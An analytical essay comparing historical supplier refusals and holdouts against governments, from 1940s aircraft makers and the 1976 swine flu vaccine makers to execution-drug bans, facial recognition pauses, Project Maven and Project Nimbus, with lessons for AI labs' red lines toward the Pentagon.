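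The manufacturers also worried about taxes. Suppose a company spent $5 million on a factory that would normally last 20 years. It could deduct $250,000 a year from its taxable profits. If the emergency ended after five years and nobody needed the factory, the company would have deducted only $1.25 million. It could deduct the rest only after abandoning the factory, when it might no longer have enough profit to deduct it from. The manufacturers wanted to deduct the whole cost while the military orders lasted.

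Officials tried to solve this without a new law. The Treasury offered to settle a factory's deductions in advance if the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy certified that the factory would be partly or wholly useless after the contract. The secretaries mostly refused because they could not know whether it would be.

On 10 July the White House agreed in principle to a faster write-off. But Roosevelt wanted Congress to pass it together with a tax on excess profits, which was much more controversial, and he did not sign the law until 8 October. The law suspended the Vinson-Trammell limits and let companies write off new defence factories over five years. The company in the example could now deduct $1 million a year.

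### How far the aircraft makers were a coalition

Neither Allen nor Brandes describes an agreement among aircraft companies to refuse contracts. Allen worked from government records and interviews with officials, so he might have missed a private one, but the companies did not need an agreement to hold out. Each faced the same profit limits and the same risk of owning a useless factory, and each could also sell to Britain, whose purchasing mission did not limit profits. A company that signed early would have taken on a risk that its competitors avoided.

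Other industries behaved similarly. In July Edward Stettinius, who oversaw industrial materials for the government's defence commission, told his colleagues that manufacturers in a light armour plate programme would not start work until the government settled the write-off. This suggests that a shared problem with the tax rules explains the delay better than a plan among aircraft makers does. In antitrust terms, the delay looks like parallel conduct combined with lobbying.

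The manufacturers also had powerful allies inside the government. William Knudsen, the commissioner for production, had been president of General Motors. The commission's lawyers drafted the proposal for a faster write-off. A Senate draft would have let the government buy some privately financed factories for as little as $1, but the senators dropped the provision after the commission, the Secretary of War and the Navy's assistant secretary objected.

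Compulsion was the main alternative. Some members of the House and Senate wanted to conscript industry, and in September Congress gave the president power to take over factories that refused defence orders. The government also began building factories with public money and leasing them to companies. Allen reports that public money eventually paid for most of the wartime expansion, so the tax concession brought in much less private capital than its supporters had hoped.

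The government later took back some of what it had conceded. Five leading aircraft makers earned $27.2 million in the first half of 1941, up 21% from a year before, while profits at 135 industrial companies rose by 30%. Time (1941) attributed the slower growth mainly to the excess profits tax. During the war the government also renegotiated contracts to recover profits it considered excessive. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry* compares Boeing, which kept only about 2% of its sales as profit in 1942, with General Motors, which kept 8.3%. The trade group chose figures that supported its complaint, but they show how easily the government could reopen a financial bargain.

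### The vaccine in the vats

In February 1976 doctors found a new flu virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. In April Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and the health department wanted 200 million doses by the end of November. Merck, Merrell, Parke-Davis and Wyeth were to make the vaccine.

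The companies accepted responsibility for their own negligence but feared lawsuits over injuries that did not result from it. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth to an infant who caught polio after a vaccination. Wyeth had put printed warnings in its cartons, but the court held that it had to warn the people who received the vaccine. The companies wanted the government to take over this duty and cover their legal costs.

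Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the dispute from interviews with officials, lawyers and insurers. Their chapters *Liability* and *Legislation* give this sequence:

| Date in 1976 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Merck's main insurer warns that cover may not be feasible "at virtually any price" |
| 24 May | Merrell breaks off six weeks of talks and demands protection from the government |
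| 16 June | The health department sends Congress a bill to cover the companies' losses |
| 25 June | An insurance trade association tells officials that existing cover will end on 30 June |
| 13 July | The health secretary brings insurers and vaccine makers together, without result |
| 30 July | The insurers announce that they will not cover the vaccine on any terms |
| 1 August | The press begins reporting deaths from a mysterious lung disease in Pennsylvania |
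| 12 August | President Ford signs a law that moves claims to the government |

Merrell was the smallest of the four companies but was due to make a quarter of the vaccine. After it walked out, a government lawyer asked about its marginal contribution, that is, whether the programme needed Merrell's production. It did. Neustadt and Fineberg think the other three companies' lawyers might have recommended a deal if Merrell had stayed. Merrell's exit therefore changed the outcome for everyone before the group had taken a common position.

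Once the insurers withdrew, all four companies refused to proceed without insurance and stopped plans to bottle the vaccine. By late July, about 100 million doses were waiting in bulk. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the government's chief auditor, found that the companies had threatened to halt production, but three of them said they had kept producing at full capacity. Holding back bottled vaccine while still making it in bulk was an effective way to bargain, because the companies could deliver fairly soon after a settlement, while every week of delay brought the government closer to the flu season without a usable dose.

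The insurers seem to have decided separately. The president of one company said its junior underwriters had noticed the problem first, and the trade association learned of the refusals by calling around the industry. The vaccine makers coordinated more openly. Lawyers for three of them jointly negotiated with the health department, and the head of the drug makers' trade association testified for the industry. He also mentioned concern about possible antitrust liability, according to an article in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*.

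The health department could not promise to pay because federal law barred officials from making open-ended commitments without authority from Congress. Many members of Congress suspected the companies of profiteering. At a hearing, Representative Henry Waxman asked whether the insurers were using the threat of an epidemic to "blackmail the American people". Before the outbreak, however, public health officials had wanted the government to take on some of this liability because they feared that lawsuits would drive companies out of the vaccine business.

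The Pennsylvania deaths, from what became known as Legionnaires' disease, made Congress more willing to act. For a few days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out on 5 August and the House committee slowed down again, but the Senate and then the House passed the bill within a week. The dispute had lasted eleven weeks from Merrell's walkout, although *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes a quick capitulation to an ultimatum. If the scare had come later, Congress might have adjourned without acting.

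The new law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-380* (1976), made the government the only defendant for injuries from the programme, but let it recover costs from a negligent company. One of the law's stated aims was to "achieve the participation" of the manufacturers. The manufacturers then obtained $230 million of cover for the remaining risk. They insured the first $10 million themselves and paid more than 60 insurers $8.65 million to cover the rest. The government reimbursed both amounts.

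The first deliveries slipped from July to October, mainly because of the dispute, and production fell about 43 million doses short of the original estimate. No epidemic came, and officials suspended the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, more than 45 million people had received the vaccine, and it may have caused about one extra case per 100,000, although later studies disagree.

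GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* found that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling about $3.16 billion. That is roughly one claim for every 15,000 people vaccinated. The government had paid only 11 claims, worth $36,600, but this early figure is a poor guide to the final cost because courts were still trying cases in the 1980s.

The insurers were right to expect unusually many claims. In the six years before the programme, companies had distributed over 70 million doses of flu vaccine and faced fewer than 20 claims. But one insurance official's estimate that defence costs alone could reach between $9.5 billion and $25 billion now looks far too high.

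Congress later made this kind of protection permanent. In 1986 it created a compensation scheme for childhood vaccines, and in 2005 it let the health secretary shield makers of emergency vaccines from lawsuits, as *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* explains.

### What made the refusals work

| | Armour plate | Aircraft | Swine flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
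| Suppliers | Two, later three | Several large makers | Four makers, plus their insurers |
| Demand | A higher price than Congress offered | Higher profits and faster tax write-offs | Protection from lawsuits |
| Evidence of joint action | Matching offers to leave; later, identical bids | Little beyond the same complaints | Joint talks, then the same refusal |
| Government's alternatives | A new supplier or its own plant, both slow | Public factories or compulsion | None in time for the flu season |
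| Urgency | Moderate | High | Very high, with a fixed season |
| Time to a settlement | About three years | About four months | Eleven weeks |
| Terms before | About $600 a ton in 1895 | Profits capped at 7 or 8%; slow write-offs | Makers liable for injuries |
| Terms after | $460 in 1898; $346 in 1906 | Caps suspended; five-year write-offs; a new profits tax | Government liable, except for negligence |

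The number of suppliers mattered less than whether the government could replace them in time. The aircraft makers were the largest group, yet got their terms much faster than the two steelmakers. The vaccine makers won fastest because nobody else could supply the vaccine before winter. The Navy could wait longer for armour and used the time to find a cheaper supplier.

The aircraft and vaccine makers could also hold out more easily than members of a typical coalition. An aircraft maker that accepted the old tax rules, or a drug company that delivered without insurance, risked serious losses whatever its competitors did. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether a group can resist a tempting separate offer. The armour makers faced that temptation more directly, and Carnegie and Bethlehem lost business and money when Midvale bid low.

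All three groups asked for something the government could pay for. Higher prices, lower taxes and legal protection cost the public money but did not restrict what the Navy did with its ships, what the Army did with its planes or whom the health department vaccinated. The government could also recover some of the money later through taxes, renegotiation or claims for negligence. Carnegie's objection to inspectors was about control over his own factory, and he never tried to limit how the Navy used the armour.

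Allies within the government helped too. Defence officials wanted the aircraft makers to have their tax write-off, and some public health officials had supported protection for vaccine makers for years. In both cases, officials who needed the product could tell Congress that meeting the suppliers' demand would also help the government. The steelmakers had less support in Congress, where many members wanted a smaller Navy as well as cheaper armour.

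These cases are a biased sample of supplier coalitions. They are documented in hearings, audits and histories partly because they delayed something the whole country was watching. The Washington lawyers' boycott of 1983 is equally well documented because the Federal Trade Commission prosecuted it. Suppliers who considered a joint refusal and gave up, or whose group collapsed after one phone call from an official, left far fewer records. The three successes therefore cannot show how often such refusals succeed, but they are more useful for showing what successful groups had in their favour.

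### What frontier AI has in common with them

The Pentagon is a small part of the labs' business, as armour was of Carnegie's, so the labs can believably threaten to stop selling to it. Like the vaccine makers, they are among only a few companies that make their product at the highest quality.

But the Pentagon is in a better position than the health department was in 1976. The department could not protect anyone with vaccine still in vats, whereas the Pentagon could keep using the models it already has. The Pentagon has also brought in more suppliers after a dispute with one of them, as the Navy did with Midvale. If it divides its work among several labs to keep them all available, it may reduce each lab's reward for undercutting the others, like the Navy did.

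The steelmakers' offer to sell their plants would not suit the labs. The offer made sense in an argument about price, because the owners would have been paid for a business they could do without. A lab that sold its model's weights to the Pentagon would lose its means of protecting its red lines.

The labs differ most from these earlier coalitions in what they demand. Their red lines would take away part of what the Pentagon wants to buy, and no tax or later renegotiation could restore it. Few of the officials who buy the models support the red lines, although the Senate Armed Services Committee has backed weaker versions. A joint request for the government to cover claims arising from military use of a model would be much closer to what the vaccine makers won. Such an agreement would protect the labs from lawsuits, but the Pentagon could still use their models for surveillance and autonomous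 weapons.

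## Past refusals to supply for particular uses

The steelmakers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers were willing to supply the government once the terms improved. Other companies have refused government customers because of how they wanted to use the product, which is closer to what Anthropic did in 2026.

A company that refuses to supply a product for a particular use may want to prevent that use, which works only if the government cannot get the product or a good substitute elsewhere. Or it may only want no part in the use, which it can achieve alone by withholding its product, even if the government's conduct does not change. A lab that wants to prevent mass surveillance therefore needs allies, while one that only wants to keep its own model out of it needs them only to share the burden of refusing.

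### Drugs for executions

Until about 2010, most American states that carried out executions used three drugs in sequence, starting with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, planned to produce it in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that it would not be used in executions. In January 2011 Hospira said it could not give that guarantee and stopped making the drug, so American hospitals lost their supply too.

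Many states switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold. In July 2011 Lundbeck changed its distribution to keep the drug from prisons while still supplying patients. A single specialty pharmacy would ship it directly to approved customers, who had to sign a promise not to resell it without permission. The pharmacy would reject orders from prisons in states that carried out executions. Lundbeck later sold the product to another company, Akorn, which agreed to keep these controls.

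Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and adopted a similar system for seven drugs the next year. It limited their sale to selected wholesalers (Pfizer, 2016). Government buyers had to certify that they would not use the drugs for penal purposes, according to JURIST's *UN rights chief welcomes Pfizer measures to prevent use of drugs* (2016). The Day's *Pfizer says it is tightening restrictions on its drugs* reported that the company would also monitor the drugs after selling them.

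Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of execution drugs, because more than 20 American and European companies had already adopted restrictions for moral or business reasons (*Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions*, Anchorage Daily News, 2016). All 25 approved makers of potential execution drugs now opposed this use, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). They had reached that position one at a time over several years, while campaigners such as the human rights group Reprieve tracked and pressed them, and there is no sign that they had an agreement. Refusing cost each company little, because prisons bought tiny amounts and hospitals kept buying the rest. The Pentagon is a much more valuable customer to an AI lab than prisons were to these companies.

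### How the states replied

States turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas followed in 2013. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, notes that the shortage also led states to use illegal sources. In 2015 federal officials stopped shipments of thiopental that Texas and Arizona had ordered from India.

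Small pharmacies were more vulnerable to public embarrassment than states, so legislatures began to hide the identities of those supplying execution drugs. Georgia made them a "confidential state secret" in 2013, and other states passed similar laws. Secrecy protected the pharmacies from protests, but it also kept drug makers from finding out whether a wholesaler had broken its contract, and kept prisoners from learning who had made the drug and how well it was made.

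Some states changed their method of execution. Tennessee brought back the electric chair in 2014 for cases where it could not get drugs, and Utah did the same with the firing squad a year later. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Other states tried new drugs. In 2014 Oklahoma used the sedative midazolam on Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after the execution began. Investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line, but the case shows that when suppliers refuse, a state may go ahead with something worse.

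Drug companies also went to court, with mixed results:

- **Arkansas, 2017.** The distributor McKesson said prison officials had bought a paralysing drug through a doctor's medical licence without revealing its purpose. Pfizer, which made the drug, had not known of the sale. A judge blocked the drug's use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days.
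- **Nevada, 2018.** A judge stopped the state from using midazolam made by Alvogen, hours before an execution. Nevada later agreed to return the drugs.
- **Nebraska, 2018.** The courts refused to help Fresenius Kabi, which suspected that the state had its drugs, and the execution took place.

The companies were suing to recover something the buyer already had. A lab that hosts its own model does not have this problem, because the customer cannot stockpile access.

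### Fewer executions for a while

American executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. They had already fallen from 98 in 1999, when every drug was easy to get, so the refusals explain only part of the decline. Juries were imposing fewer death sentences, and courts were blocking some executions for other reasons.

There is better evidence that the refusals delayed executions. The Day reported that shortages and court challenges had halted executions for months at a time, and in Ohio for years. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* predicted that the ban would have little effect on states that used a single drug, because they depended on fewer suppliers than three-drug states.

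South Carolina executed no one for 13 years after May 2011, mostly because it could not get drugs, although it also fought in court over other methods. In 2023 it passed a law keeping its suppliers' identities secret, and it obtained pentobarbital within months. It resumed executions in September 2024. The federal government had also found a secret source of the drug. After 17 years without an execution, it executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. In 2025 the states executed more than 45 people, the most in over a decade.

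Ohio is an exception. Governor Mike DeWine postponed executions because he feared that drug makers would stop selling the state medicines for its patients if it used any of them in executions. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. The prospect of losing the whole supply had more effect there than the refusal to supply drugs for one use. An AI lab could similarly threaten to withdraw its model from all military work, but the Pentagon would probably treat the threat as proof that the lab is unreliable.

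The drug makers' refusals therefore kept most of their own products out of executions, delayed many executions and made the supply more secret. Lethal injection continued even though every approved manufacturer eventually refused, because a pharmacy with modest equipment could make an adequate substitute. Open-weight models could likewise be an adequate substitute if all the frontier labs refused the Pentagon.

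### Facial recognition in June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or limited sales of facial recognition within four days, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (New America, 2020) gives the dates for IBM and Amazon, and *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) gives the date for Microsoft.

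| Company | Announcement | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | No more general-purpose facial recognition software for anyone | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon, 10 June | No police use of its Rekognition software for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft, 11 June | No sales to US police until a national law governs the technology | Wrote the ban into its service terms |

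The companies' decisions look like lawful parallel conduct, and nothing public suggests that they coordinated. *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem* (Meyer and Murray, 2020) describes each company as following the one before. Each had its own reason to act, because protests were spreading across the country and IBM's announcement made silence from the others more noticeable. The three also chose different limits, which would be odd if they had agreed on a common position.

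The companies gave up little by refusing to sell facial recognition to police. MeriTalk reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not sold the technology to police departments. IBM's business was so small that the Associated Press thought the decision unlikely to affect its profits, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. Amazon did have police customers, but it committed to only a one-year pause. Companies that give up so little can act together without a pledge or a penalty, so the episode is weak evidence that AI labs would do the same over contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

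Few police forces had to change suppliers. Most had been buying from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview AI, which built its database from billions of photographs on the internet, and these companies kept selling to them. In 2021 the federal audit office found that 20 agencies with law enforcement officers were using facial recognition, and in 2023 Clearview told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

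Amazon had hoped a year would give Congress "enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to Computer Weekly, but Congress passed no national law. Some cities banned their own departments from using the technology, whichever company made the software. San Francisco did so in 2019, and Boston followed two weeks after the companies' announcements.

The companies' policies also turned out to be narrow. IBM defended its British contract, worth about £55 million, by saying the system was not "general-purpose". In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons. Amazon replied that its pause covered only police use of face matching in criminal investigations.

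Amazon's restriction covered only one type of customer, so other governments could still use the product. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* says The Guardian cited leaked documents and military sources in November 2026 in reporting that Israel's army had moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for facial recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* describes the documents as alleged. If they are genuine, Amazon's software helped an army identify people under occupation while Amazon was refusing to let American sheriffs use it to identify shoplifters. AI labs could avoid this result by defining red lines based on what the model is used for instead of who uses it.

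### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with software. Google supplied some of the technology through a subcontract, which most of its staff learned about from the press in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

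A week later Google published principles for its AI work. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue other work with the military. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. Google thus gave up far more potential business than the technology companies did in 2020.

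*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists Maven as an example of successful pressure from below, stating that employee protests halted Google's contracts. That is accurate about the contracts, but the Pentagon had nine months' notice and the project continued. Microsoft and Amazon took on some of the work, and Palantir became the main contractor. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. By then Maven combined many kinds of intelligence and helped officers choose targets. Claude ran on it until the Pentagon removed the model in 2026.

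There is little sign that Google's departure slowed the military for long. It may even have helped Palantir, which was happy to advertise its defence work, win a market that Google could have dominated. The employees did keep their own work out of the project, and for several years their protest affected what Google would bid for.

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial or reversible and depended partly on whether alternatives were available. Google's pledge fits both findings. The company removed its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google had made the pledge to the public and its staff, and could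 change it without their consent. In 2026, hundreds of employees asked Google to refuse classified work, but it signed a classified contract anyway.

### Project Nimbus: a buyer prepares for refusal

Israel's government had seen such protests before it drew up its own cloud contract. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon, which host data and provide computing and AI tools for ministries and the armed forces. When asked whether the companies could shut the services down, Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, said, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." He added that they could not deny service to particular government bodies either, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*. The companies also had to set up local subsidiaries under Israeli law. The contract initially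 runs for seven years, and Israel can extend it to 23.

Google knew the terms it was accepting in its Project Nimbus contract with Israel. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to sign "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which the government could also change without Google's agreement, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). An internal report predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict what the defence ministry moved to the cloud. A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the military. The internal report also estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion over five years, including sales to private companies, according to The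 Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

The most detailed account comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, which The Wire republished. Leaked finance ministry documents indicate that Google and Amazon are barred from cutting Israel off, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as it likes, provided that it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms resemble the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, but add a penalty for cutting off service.

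The documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must reportedly send Israel a small payment whose amount indicates the court's country by its telephone code. An order from the United States, whose code is 1, would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels. Both companies denied evading their legal duties, and the finance ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it makes companies break the law.

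Google says that its acceptable use policy governs Nimbus and that the contract is not directed at sensitive military work. But the government's overview of the contract states that only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies, and the finance ministry keeps that version confidential. Google's second internal report concluded that any conflict between the two sets of rules would be resolved in the customer's favour. Google may therefore have no practical way to enforce its public policy.

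In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's standard terms, which applied to Israel's defence ministry, forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lawyers working for the company found evidence supporting parts of the report by examining only Microsoft's own business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. On 25 September Smith told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services for the unit.

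A supplier can therefore discover some misuse without reading a customer's files, although Microsoft looked only after journalists had told it what to look for. Microsoft could also act quickly, because it had kept the right to do so. But it continued to supply the ministry with other services, and removing its product from the surveillance did not end the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the army planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

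Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft in the original tender partly because they were willing to accept Israel's controls. Google, Amazon and their competitors would all have had to refuse the clause before bidding to keep it out of the contract. Once Google and Amazon had signed, they would have breached the contract and faced penalties even if they had both gone back on the clause at the same time.
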